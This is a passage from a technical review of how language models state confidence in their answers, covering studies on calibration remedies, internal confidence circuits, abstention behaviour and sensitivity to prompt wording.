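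The prompt in that experiment introduced the position with "Note that your previous answer was", and tests on four models showed that the word "your" accounted for most of the effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used "your answer" in their prompts for percentages and phrases when the answer was in the assistant's turn, and "the answer" when it was in the user's. This difference in wording may account for some of the 18.1- and 26.8-point confidence gaps.

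Habits learned in training may also contribute. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same errors either in the user's turn or at the start of the model's own reply. Across 14 open non-reasoning models, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's reply. Tsui attributes this to training examples, which rarely show an assistant correcting itself. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap. Because the two versions differ only in the marker for whose turn it is, Tsui claims an effect of conversational role and leaves open whether it matters who wrote the error.

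On balance, a bias towards the model's own answers explains more of this evidence than distrust of users does. Distrust is also hard to reconcile with the totals in the user's turn, which were still about 135% for P(True) and 243% for percentages. It is still unclear how much of the gap comes from authorship and how much from wording and habit.

### Moving the answer to the user's turn

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose a remedy that is easy to apply. A program puts the question and the model's answer in a new user message and asks how likely the answer is to be correct. This takes one extra call, like any two-stage method, and works with any chat service. It cannot help one-stage confidence, which the model writes in the same reply as the answer.

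The table gives averages over the six models on MMLU, with all four options scored.

| Method | ECE, base model | ECE, assistant's turn | ECE, user's turn | Brier score, user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.208 |
| Percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.352 |
| Phrase | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 | 0.181 |

For P(True), the move recovered about half of the calibration lost between the base model and the assistant. Percentages came close to the base models' calibration, but that was already bad. A scorer that gave every option 25% would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875 here. On average, only the phrases had a better Brier score than that, and only slightly.

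Many P(True) prompts already put the answer in the user's message, so there is nothing further to gain from putting it there. Wang and Stengel-Eskin include it there as a "candidate answer" and score only answers that the models gave. On TriviaQA, the expected calibration error (ECE) of P(True) was still between 0.19 and 0.39 for four models with up to 8 billion parameters.

It is also unclear whether the move helps to find wrong answers, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured calibration and average confidence but not AUROC. If it lowered every score by the same amount, rescaling the scores would work as well. Tsui's results on real mistakes are not encouraging. When the models' own uncorrected errors were placed in the user's turn, the models detected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

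### Dividing by the confidence in rival answers

Wang and Stengel-Eskin's method, DINCO, includes a step that corrects the excessive totals by dividing the model's confidence in an answer by its total confidence in all the competing answers. This step assumes that the model inflates its confidence in each answer by roughly the same factor, which the division cancels.

The model first produces rival answers, or distractors. With access to token probabilities, a program can search for the likeliest alternatives. Without it, the prompt asks for a list. Rating the rivals in separate queries keeps the model from making the numbers add up by arithmetic. Finally, if $c_0$ is the confidence in the main answer and $c_j$ the confidence in rival $j$, the corrected confidence is

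$$\hat c_0=\frac{c_0}{\max\bigl(1,\;c_0+\sum_j w_j c_j\bigr)}.$$

A small language model sets the weights $w_j$, lowering the weight of any rival that repeats another or doesn't contradict the main answer. Without these weights, ECE for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA rose from 0.171 to 0.358. The maximum leaves the confidence unchanged when the total is below 100%, in case the search found no plausible rival.

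Suppose a model gives 90% to its answers to two questions. On the first, it also gives two rival answers 80% and 60%, so dividing by the total of 230% lowers its confidence to 39%. On the second, the rivals get 5% and 3%, and the 90% stands because the total is under 100%. The correction separates two answers that had the same score, so it can improve ranking, which rescaling a single score cannot do. It doesn't help when the model is confident in a wrong answer and gives every rival a low score.

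The full method averages the corrected confidence with sampling agreement. The table compares it with its parts and with the probability the model assigns to the answer, which needs no extra call to the model.

| Score | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA: ECE | AUROC | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.644 |
| P(True) divided by the total | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.164 | 0.729 |
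| Agreement among ten answers | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| DINCO (five rivals, five samples) | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.786 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.149 | 0.819 | 0.263 | 0.800 |

Division improved both calibration and ranking in both settings, but for GPT-4.1 the plain probability of the answer still gave the best ranking. The method also depends heavily on token probabilities. When DINCO used only GPT-4.1's text, with stated percentages in place of P(True), its ECE was 0.161 and its AUROC fell to 0.605, well below that of simple agreement.

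DINCO requires more than one short call to the model. With five rivals and five samples, it used 32% more computation than drawing ten answers, or about 10% more when the model wrote and rated each rival in one step. Multiple-choice questions take less computation because the rivals are already given, so a four-option question needs only three more ratings. But if a model gives all four options 80%, dividing each by their sum yields 25%, which doesn't help the user choose between them.

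## How a confidence score forms inside the model

The experiments so far changed a model's training or prompt and measured its stated confidence. With an open model, researchers can also examine the internal computation that produces that confidence. Two studies from 2026 did this, and their findings seem to conflict. One concludes that stated confidence reflects a rich evaluation of the answer. The other traces high confidence in wrong answers to a small set of components that respond little to whether an answer is right.

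A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A token's activations can draw on those of earlier tokens, but not later ones, through a mechanism called attention. Researchers intervene on activations to see how the output shifts. Steering adds a fixed pattern to the activations, patching copies activations from one run of the model into another, and ablation removes the information an activation carries, often by overwriting it with an average over many questions. Researchers also use probes, simple formulas fitted to predict something, such as stated confidence, from the activations. A probe shows that information is present, but it takes an intervention to show that the model uses it.

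### A signal just after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines when Google's Gemma 3 27B computes its confidence. The prompt showed Gemma a TriviaQA question and its earlier answer, then asked it to rate its confidence using one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any reasoning. The ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

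Gemma might compute its rating from the question and answer only at the end of the prompt, on the colon after the word "Confidence". Or it might evaluate the answer as soon as it has read it, and retrieve the result at the colon. To find out which, the researchers examined the line break straight after the answer. Its activations can't depend on the request for a rating, which comes later, so if changing them changes the rating, Gemma has already done some evaluation by that point.

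| Test | What the researchers did | Layers with the strongest effect at the line break | Layers at the final colon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Added a high- or low-confidence pattern | 21–25 | 30–35 |
| Patching | Garbled the answer, then restored the activations at one position | 25 | After 30 |
| Noising (ablation) | Overwrote the activations with an average | 25 | After 30 |
| Swap | Inserted activations from another question | 26 | Later than at the line break |

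The steering pattern was the average activation on 25 answers rated "Almost certain" minus the average on 25 rated "No chance". All 50 answers were right, so the pattern could not simply encode whether an answer was correct. Adding the pattern at the line break raised Gemma's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered that confidence.

In the patching test, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which lowered the model's stated confidence to the lowest phrase. Restoring the original activations at the line break in layer 25 alone recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while doing the same at the next token recovered none. Intervening on that next token had no effect in the other tests either, so disturbing just any position near the answer isn't enough to change the rating.

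The swap test suggests that the line break stores more than the content of the answer. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of the low-confidence question. Both shifts were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar confidence. If the line break stored only the answer's content, activations from a different question should have changed the rating in no particular direction.

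The researchers also blocked attention between positions to trace the signal's route. Blocking the final colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. With a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed about 21%. This had no effect with the longer ten-phrase prompt, probably because the signal could still reach the colon through the hundred or more tokens in between.

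Information about the answer also reaches the rating by routes other than the line break. In the longer prompt, hiding the answer from every later token changed 70% of ratings, compared with 40% when the line break alone could still draw on the answer. Kumaran and colleagues describe the stored signal as the dominant mechanism in the settings they studied, but allow that others may contribute. The prompt also stated that Gemma had given the answer earlier, which may itself trigger an evaluation.

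### More information than token probabilities

Gemma's stated confidence seems to reflect more than how probable the answer's tokens were. Six summaries of those probabilities, including the average and the minimum, together explained 10% of the variation in its ratings. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

The extra 38% is variation in Gemma's stated confidence, and some of it may be bias. If Gemma rated every answer about a familiar subject highly, for example, its ratings would also vary in ways that token probabilities couldn't explain. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the ratings did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71. The 38% also comes from probing layer 40, well after the layers where steering worked best, so it may include information that Gemma doesn't use.

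The main pattern held for Gemma on mathematics and MMLU questions and for Qwen 2.5 7B. It held only partly for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, where patching and swapping at the line break worked but overwriting the line break had no effect. The probes also detected information about confidence in the model's written working, especially near its end, which suggests the model could use that information instead.

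### A small circuit behind confident errors

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, answer three sets of questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99 in a second turn. For each wrong answer, the researchers copied the conversation and replaced only that answer with the correct one, so any change in confidence had to come from the answer.

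To measure confidence before the model wrote a number, they compared the raw scores $z_c$ that the model gave to the first tokens of high and low numbers:

$$S=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{c\in H}z_c-\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{c\in L}z_c.$$

Here $H$ contains six numbers from 70 to 99, and $L$ contains six from 0 to 30. A high $S$ means the model leans towards a high rating. When the true answer replaced the wrong one, changes in $S$ correlated with changes in the number the model wrote, at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama.

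Showing the model the true answer sometimes raised its confidence $S$, sometimes made little difference, and sometimes lowered $S$ sharply. The researchers searched for the source of overconfidence only in the cases with a sharp drop, in which the model had started out confident in its error.

The search estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the drop. It multiplied the change in what the connection carried by the sensitivity of $S$ to that change, averaging the sensitivity over five points between the two runs. The 3,000 highest-ranked connections made up less than 0.6% of the 527,743 in Qwen and less than 0.5% of the 693,267 in Llama. With only these connections active, the models reproduced at least 70% of the difference in $S$ between the two conversations. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of $S$ on the two question sets used for this test.

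The most important components were mainly in the middle and late layers. Eight of Qwen's top ten on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, were also in its top ten on both other sets. This suggests that the model forms its confidence score in much the same way whatever the subject.

It is less clear that the circuit's function is to inflate confidence. In a control test, Zhao and colleagues replaced the model's wrong answer with another plausible wrong answer or an unrelated phrase, and confidence fell about as much as when they substituted the true answer. They conclude that the circuit responds to the answer the model has chosen, largely regardless of whether it is right. But a model that gives a wrong answer the highest probability should rate every alternative lower, including the true one. The circuit could therefore be an ordinary mechanism for rating answers that is working from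 mistaken probabilities.

Repeating the search after replacing right answers with wrong ones would help decide between these readings. The closest test so far used the wrong answers for which the truth had raised confidence. It found a different circuit, with none of the same components in its top ten. The result therefore depends heavily on which errors the search uses.

### Whether the corrected scores still find errors

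Zhao and colleagues next changed the ten highest-ranked components whenever the model rated an answer, this time on all questions, including those it had answered correctly. One method replaced each component's activation at the end of the prompt with a fixed average. The other steered the activation by subtracting part of the difference in activation between the wrong-answer and true-answer conversations. The table shows results on PopQA.

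| Change to the ten components | Qwen: ECE | Brier score | Llama: ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 0.430 | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Overwriting with an average | 0.295 | 0.244 | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Steering, strength 0.6 | 0.145 | 0.146 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Steering, strength 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.031 | 0.163 |

Llama's ECE of 0.018 does not by itself show that the repair is almost complete. A model that is right a fifth of the time can get an ECE of zero, with a Brier score of $0.2\times0.8=0.16$, by stating 20% for every answer.

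Llama's own accuracy was probably about that low. If its original confidence hardly varied, its Brier score of 0.495 was roughly $a(1-a)+0.570^2$, where $a$ is its accuracy, which gives an accuracy of about 22%. Always stating 22% would give a Brier score of about 0.17. Overwriting gave 0.161, so the corrected scores were probably close to a constant. Stronger steering gave almost the same Brier score, as expected if it also flattened the differences between answers.

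Steering at strength 0.5 left a higher ECE but gave the best Brier score, 0.146, so it must have preserved more of the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues evaluated the corrections with ECE and the Brier score but not AUROC, so how much more is uncertain. On MMLU, Llama's Brier score never fell below 0.242, close to the 0.25 it would get by always stating 50%.

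For improving calibration in practice, changing the circuit has little advantage over rescaling the model's stated confidence scores. Platt scaling, fitted on half of the answers labeled for correctness, reached an ECE of 0.008 for Llama on PopQA. It also beat both interventions in the other three comparisons, and it needs no access to activations. Zhao and colleagues present the interventions mainly as further evidence that these components influence confidence, and don't claim to outperform methods like Platt scaling. They found a similar effect in Qwen2.5-7B, where steering cut ECE on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068.

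### How much the score depends on the answer

A model's confidence in its answer should change when the answer changes. In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) tested whether it does in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They sampled up to 30 answers to each question and recorded the probabilities each model gave to the possible confidence ratings after each answer. They then compared these distributions in pairs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

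Most of the divergences were close to zero. Some of the paired answers may have been rewordings of each other, which should get the same rating, so this test alone could exaggerate the problem. But the ratings also ranked answers poorly. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three sets of questions, their AUROC before any correction was between 0.50 and 0.56.

Seo and colleagues also estimated that less attention flows from the rating back to the answer than to the question. In Gemma 3, the final colon gets its information from the line break and not from the answer directly. This relay doesn't fully explain the low figure, because the estimate combines attention across layers and is meant to include indirect routes.

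The two sets of results are easier to reconcile because they involve different kinds of answers. Gemma 3's confidence collapsed when a meaningless average replaced the answer, whereas the near-identical ratings were for answers the model itself might have given. A model can detect that a garbled answer doesn't fit the question and still give similar ratings to two plausible answers, which are the ones a user needs to tell apart.

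The remedy that Seo and colleagues propose trains the model on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same TriviaQA question. The training penalizes the model if the two answers get similar distributions of ratings, if the right answer's average rating $\mu_{\text{right}}$ isn't far enough above the wrong one's, or if the two averages don't add up to one:

$$\text{penalty}=\bigl|1-(\mu_{\text{right}}+\mu_{\text{wrong}})\bigr|.$$

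Another term keeps the model able to produce the right answer. For Gemma 2, AUROC rose from 0.527 to 0.774 on TriviaQA and from 0.501 to 0.659 on MMLU, which was not in the training data. Instructing the model to consider its answer had raised AUROC to only 0.539 on TriviaQA and 0.504 on MMLU.

The improvement is consistent with the idea that ignoring the answer causes poor ratings, but doesn't prove it. ConfTuner, an earlier method, trains stated confidence with a version of the Brier score and doesn't specifically require ratings to differ between answers to the same question. It still had a higher AUROC than ADVICE for two of the three models, including Gemma 2 (0.827 on TriviaQA).

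### Separate directions for confidence and accuracy

A model could contain good information about its accuracy but base its stated confidence on something else. Miao and Ungar looked for this in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) by training two probes on the base model Qwen2.5-7B. One used activations from a prompt that never mentioned confidence to predict how often the model would solve a problem over 50 attempts. The other predicted the confidence the model stated when asked whether it could solve the problem.

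On new questions, one probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy and the other explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence. But the directions they used were almost unrelated. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Two probes can use different directions to read related information, so Miao and Ungar also compared a set of ten directions for accuracy with a set of ten for stated confidence. The angles between the two sets were close to those between random sets.

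A different way of finding the directions gave a less extreme result. This method compares average activations for high and low confidence, and for high and low accuracy. The resulting confidence and accuracy directions had a similarity of up to 0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating, but as low as −0.63 when it asked for both a rating and a solution. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving the problem interferes with judging it. However, that prompt asks for the rating first, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The change must therefore come from the instructions or from preparation for solving the problem.

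All of these prompts ask for confidence before the model has answered, so the result is closer to P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, than to a rating of a finished answer. The result shows that a 7-billion-parameter base model can represent how hard a question is for it but use little of that information when it states a confidence score.

The researchers then used the accuracy probe to choose a target for each question and steered the stated number towards it. On mathematics problems, this reduced Mistral 7B's ECE from 0.351 to 0.033 and Qwen's from 0.360 to 0.107. The result confirms that the accuracy information is present inside the model and that steering can move the stated number to match it. But a program with access to the probe could display the probe's estimate without steering the model.

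### Whether models act on their confidence

If a model uses its internal confidence, that confidence should affect choices such as whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA into multiple-choice questions with four options. Four models first had to choose an answer, and later saw the same questions with a fifth option to abstain.

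GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it was allowed to abstain, it abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. The best predictor of abstention was the probability GPT-4o had given its chosen option in the first round, after temperature scaling. Ten more points of confidence made abstention about 12 points less likely. This effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o got it right over 20 runs. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, so GPT-4o may have abstained on some questions more because it rejected all the options than because it was unsure.

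To test whether confidence causally affects abstention, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B's activations from low to high confidence. Abstention fell from 66.5% to 7.0%, and accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. The researchers derived the steering pattern by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred answering to abstaining with questions on which it preferred answering only slightly, so the pattern may include a general push towards answering as well as confidence in the answer. They attributed 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence and 26% to changes in the rule for abstaining.

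This experiment steered the model just before the answer, a position where steering had no effect on Gemma's ratings in the TriviaQA experiment. The difference in question format may explain this. In a multiple-choice question, the model can compare the options before it answers, while in a free-text question it has no finished answer to evaluate yet.

Models also responded to an explicit threshold, but not exactly. The researchers told GPT-4o to abstain if its confidence was below $T$%, and varied $T$. For a confidence of $c$%, the fitted threshold at which it abstained half the time was roughly

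$$T_{50}=1.80\,c-97.6.$$

At 80% confidence this gives a threshold of 46%, so GPT-4o abstained on about half of the questions it was 80% confident about, even when the instructions allowed it to answer with any confidence above 46%. The same prompt had little effect on Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tested 20 rewordings. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%, and they used the one with the highest abstention rate.

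Stated confidence helped predict when all four models would abstain, even after controlling for token probabilities, but it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model's stated confidence can therefore be related to its behavior without being accurate.

### How far the findings fit together

The stored signal in Gemma 3 and the circuit in the two 3-billion-parameter models may belong to different stages of one process. Zhao's team intervened only at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its rating. In Qwen2.5-3B, most of the important components were in the last third of the layers. In Gemma 3, the signal reached the end of the prompt about halfway through the layers, so later components could still push the rating up.

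Suppose a stored signal would give one answer 40% confidence and another 70%, but later components raise these to 90% and 95%. The ranking stays the same, but the calibration is poor. If the model then rounds both scores to 95%, the ranking is lost too, although the activations still contain the difference.

This account is plausible but untested, since neither team ran the other's experiment on the same model. Model size and the choice of questions may also matter. Kumaran's team sampled questions across the range of confidence, while Zhao's team looked for a circuit only in errors where the true answer had sharply lowered confidence. A circuit found that way can't show how the model rates a typical answer. The prompt matters as well. On TriviaQA, Qwen 2.5 7B had an AUROC of 0.65 with the ten-phrase prompt, while the three models of similar size in the ADVICE experiments scored between 0.52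 and 0.56 with other rating scales.

The training results give the best reason to think that small models have more information than their stated confidence reflects. ADVICE started with only 4,000 TriviaQA questions and trained on those the model already answered correctly. This can hardly have taught the model many new facts, yet its ratings then separated right answers from wrong ones much better, including on questions from other datasets. The training probably taught the model to make better use of information it already had.

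## An audit of stated confidence against ten samples

Comparing stated confidence with other scores on the same questions can help estimate how much information it leaves out. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence, agreement among ten sampled answers, and the score from a classifier run on the model's internal state. They preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and pass marks before running it. Two of the five hypotheses failed outright: that stated confidence would survive a change of format, and that sampling agreement would be the best calibrated of the three scores.

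The researchers tested five Qwen2.5 models: instruction-tuned versions with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter base model. Each model answered 500 questions from each of six sets, giving 30 combinations of model and question set. Three sets are factual (PopQA questions about well-known subjects, PopQA questions about obscure ones, and SimpleQA), and three are mathematical (GSM8K, easier MATH problems, and harder MATH problems). A human check of 200 automatic grades confirmed 195 of them. The other five were correct mathematical answers that the program had marked wrong.

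### One confidence in three formats

Each model expressed its confidence in three ways. One prompt asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, and another asked for one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". A third let the model answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If the same confidence produced all three replies, the questions should rank in roughly the same order by each. The researchers measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, and required a correlation of at least 0.60.

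| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

The 0.60 requirement was strict for the answer-or-pass format, because a two-way choice could not correlate above 0.87 with an evenly spread score even if the model always passed on its least confident questions. But the results are far below that maximum too.

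Crowding probably explains part of the failure. Of the 15,000 numeric replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, and a score that hardly varies can't correlate strongly with anything. The choices to pass are harder to explain this way. With confidence $c$, answering earns on average

$$c-2(1-c)=3c-2,$$

which is positive whenever $c$ is above two thirds. At 90% confidence, an answer is worth 0.7 points and a pass nothing. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more, about 3,500 questions in all. A program that relied on the number would show those answers, and one that let the model choose would withhold them. For these models, the choice of format therefore matters a great deal in practice.

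The audit covered only small models from one family. A fifth of the numeric replies came from the base model, which used almost only two of the five labels, "certain" and "no idea". Larger models may be more consistent. In the abstention experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, stated confidence helped predict when GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two other models would abstain.

Some newer models have the opposite mismatch and answer when their stated confidence is too low to justify it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty $\lambda$ for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. The best policy is to answer only if confidence is at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 67% for a penalty of 2 and 91% for a penalty of 10. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the models kept answering almost every question. GPT-5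 nano's stated confidence averaged only 51%, but at penalties of 10 or more its choices matched the best policy just 19% of the time.

When a program applied the policy to the stated numbers instead, all ten models lost fewer points. But they all still scored below zero, the score a system would get by passing on every question. The policy helped because it reduced the number of answers, but the stated numbers were not good enough to pick out answers worth the risk.

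Prompting can make models decline to answer more often. With no special instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of PopQA questions and got 53% of those answers wrong. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave it a prompt that asked for its confidence, offered 0.4 points for declining to answer, and told it to be truthful and humble. It then answered 56% of the questions and got 36% of those answers wrong. Selecting the same share of answers by stated confidence alone gave a slightly lower error rate for this model, 32%, but the full prompt did better for the two other models tested.

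### Splitting the Brier score

A decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1973, for weather forecasts, gives a formula for the three parts of the Brier score. Sort $n$ answers into groups of similar confidence. Let group $m$ have $n_m$ answers, average confidence $\bar c_m$ and accuracy $a_m$, and let $a$ be the accuracy over all answers. Then

$$\text{Brier}\approx\underbrace{\sum_m\frac{n_m}{n}(\bar c_m-a_m)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_m\frac{n_m}{n}(a_m-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{base uncertainty}}.$$

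The two sides are exactly equal when all answers in a group have the same confidence.

Reliability measures how poorly calibrated the confidence is, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the groups separate right answers from wrong ones, so higher is better, and it is zero if every group is right equally often. Base uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. ECE uses the same gaps as the reliability term without squaring them, and it does not measure resolution.

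Ghosh and colleagues had all three scores for 842 test questions, from ten of the 30 combinations. The models got 28.15% of these right, so the base uncertainty is $0.2815\times0.7185=0.202$. Assigning 28% confidence to every answer would give a Brier score of 0.202.

| Score | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.0366 | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.1713 |
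| Classifier on internal state | 0.0500 | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.1524 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.0704 | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.1465 |

For agreement, the formula gives $0.0081-0.0637+0.2023=0.1467$, close to the reported figure. Agreement's calibration penalty is 0.006 larger than that of stated confidence, but its resolution is 0.032 larger, so it has the better Brier score. Choosing between the two by ECE would favor stated confidence, which separates right answers from wrong ones half as well. Computing ECE with ten groups instead of fifteen nearly closes the gap between stated confidence and the classifier (0.0326 and 0.0338), but agreement's ECE remains about twice as high.

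The stated confidence in this table comes from the five labels, each of which the researchers converted to a fixed probability. They did not run the same comparison with the 0–100 numbers, which might well have done worse because most of them were 90 or higher.

The classifier did surprisingly well, given that it was never trained on whether answers were right. It uses the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the model answers, to predict whether ten samples will disagree more than usual. Part of its success may come from the question's wording. Its predictions became useful about 7% of the way through the layers on average for factual questions and 28% for mathematical ones. In nine of eleven factual combinations, the classifier at that early layer did no better than a simple one that used only the words in the prompt.

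### What recalibration did to the comparison

Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated the scores separately for each combination of model and question set before computing these results. They don't name the method, but recalibration changes what the low ECE of stated confidence means.

GPT-4o mini's results on SimpleQA showed that recalibration can bring ECE close to zero even when the score is of little use. The ECE of 0.0366 was also measured after recalibration on graded answers, so it does not apply to the uncorrected "certain" that a user reads on the screen.

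In nine of the ten combinations, recalibrated stated confidence never rose above 50%. The scoring rule from the format test requires 67% confidence, so a program using stated confidence would decline to answer every question in those nine. Agreement scores were more widely spread. Across the 831 matched questions in the preregistered run, 90 answers scored above 50% on agreement but below it on stated confidence, and nine did the reverse. All 90 came from only two combinations: the 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and the larger instruction-tuned model on well-known subjects.

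Recalibrating each combination separately also adds to the resolution of every score. A scorer that gave each answer the average accuracy of its combination would have some resolution once the ten combinations were pooled, even though it could not distinguish between two answers from the same model on the same question set. The rank correlation between stated confidence and the classifier's score was 0.086 before recalibration and 0.83 after, and Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of that rise to differences in difficulty between combinations.

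If, for example, 0.020 of each score's resolution came from these differences, agreement would have 0.044 left and stated confidence 0.012. Agreement's lead within a single question set would then be almost fourfold instead of twofold. The selection of questions probably also favoured stated confidence. Stated confidence was available in only 12 of the 30 combinations, partly because the protocol excluded any combination where the model used fewer than three distinct values. That rule removed the base model entirely and some of the least informative labels.

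### Which changes of wording matter

Small changes of format, such as asking for a percentage instead of a decimal, usually have smaller effects than moving from a number to a label or a choice. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared the decimal and percentage requests in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions with up to ten options. With the decimal request, average stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points. The percentage request moved that gap by less than 10 points in four of the models and halved it in the fifth, though the fifth model's figure rests on a single version of the question prompt. A shift of under 10 points can push an answer over a fixed cut-off, but the models are badly overconfident with either request.

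The wording of the question before the confidence request caused a more serious problem. When Mistral 7B judged whether film reviews were positive, a program could read only 0.2% of its confidence replies with one version of the question prompt, compared with 94% to 99% with three other versions. Asking for a percentage raised the 0.2% to 32%. A developer who checked only the calibration of readable replies could miss this failure.

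Changing the range of the confidence scale has a modest effect unless the new range is unusual. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six main models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the usual 0–100 scale, each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini's stated confidence was 100 in 68% of cases, and 79% of those answers were right. They measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones relative to the model's performance on the task, with 1 as the ideal. A scale from 0 to 20 raised this measure from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and by at most 0.08 for any model. A scale from 60 to 100 lowered it to 0.69 for GPT-5.2, because the models still clustered near the top.

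GPT-5.2's AUROC was 0.88 on the usual scale, even though 42% of its replies were exactly 95. Confidence scores that cluster on one value can still rank answers well if the other scores help separate correct answers from incorrect ones. This is a good reason not to extend the audit's results for small Qwen models to the strongest models.

Replacing numbers with phrases is riskier, especially for smaller models. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, asked nine models to state their confidence in the same answers in seven ways, five with numbers and two with phrases. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation of stated confidence across the seven requests averaged 0.055. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it was 0.249, nearly as large as the 0.272 that random numbers would give. Even GPT-4o's confidence occasionally varied widely, ranging from 5% to 95% for one answer. Changing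 the scale or a key word usually preserved the ranking of answers by confidence better than switching to phrases did. Models with up to 32 billion parameters had particular trouble with phrases presented as lettered options.

Xia and colleagues rank stated confidence as the least robust of five methods, but they did not test all five the same way. They varied the request for confidence when testing stated confidence, whereas for P(True) they varied the instruction to answer the question and kept the true-or-false prompt fixed. When they varied only the answer instruction for stated confidence too, its average standard deviation fell from 0.096 to 0.032, below the 0.061 for P(True). A developer can avoid much of the problem by choosing one confidence request and keeping it. Despite being less steady in that comparison, P(True) ranked answers considerably better, with an average AUROC of 0.774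 against 0.629 for stated confidence.

### The same answer after different prompts

Token probabilities also depend on the prompt, which can change the result when researchers compare them with stated confidence. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions, or 20 settings. They used the one-stage prompt from Tian and colleagues to get a short answer and a stated probability. Then they kept both fixed and computed the average probability of the answer's tokens after different prompts. (The average is a geometric mean, so longer answers don't automatically score lower.)

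| Text before the answer | Average token score | AUROC of token score |
|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess, the question and "Answer:" | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout, which was clearly better than the token score after a bare question and somewhat worse than the token score after the original prompt. In eight of the 20 settings, the prompt changed which of the two measures was better, counting only cases where the difference was statistically clear under both prompts.

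Most of the change came from the instruction to be brief. A chat model given only a question is likely to reply in a full sentence, which lowers the probability of a short answer. Asking for a confidence figure barely changed the ranking. The number of groups used to compute ECE also mattered little. With anywhere from 5 to 50 groups, the better-calibrated score changed in eight settings.

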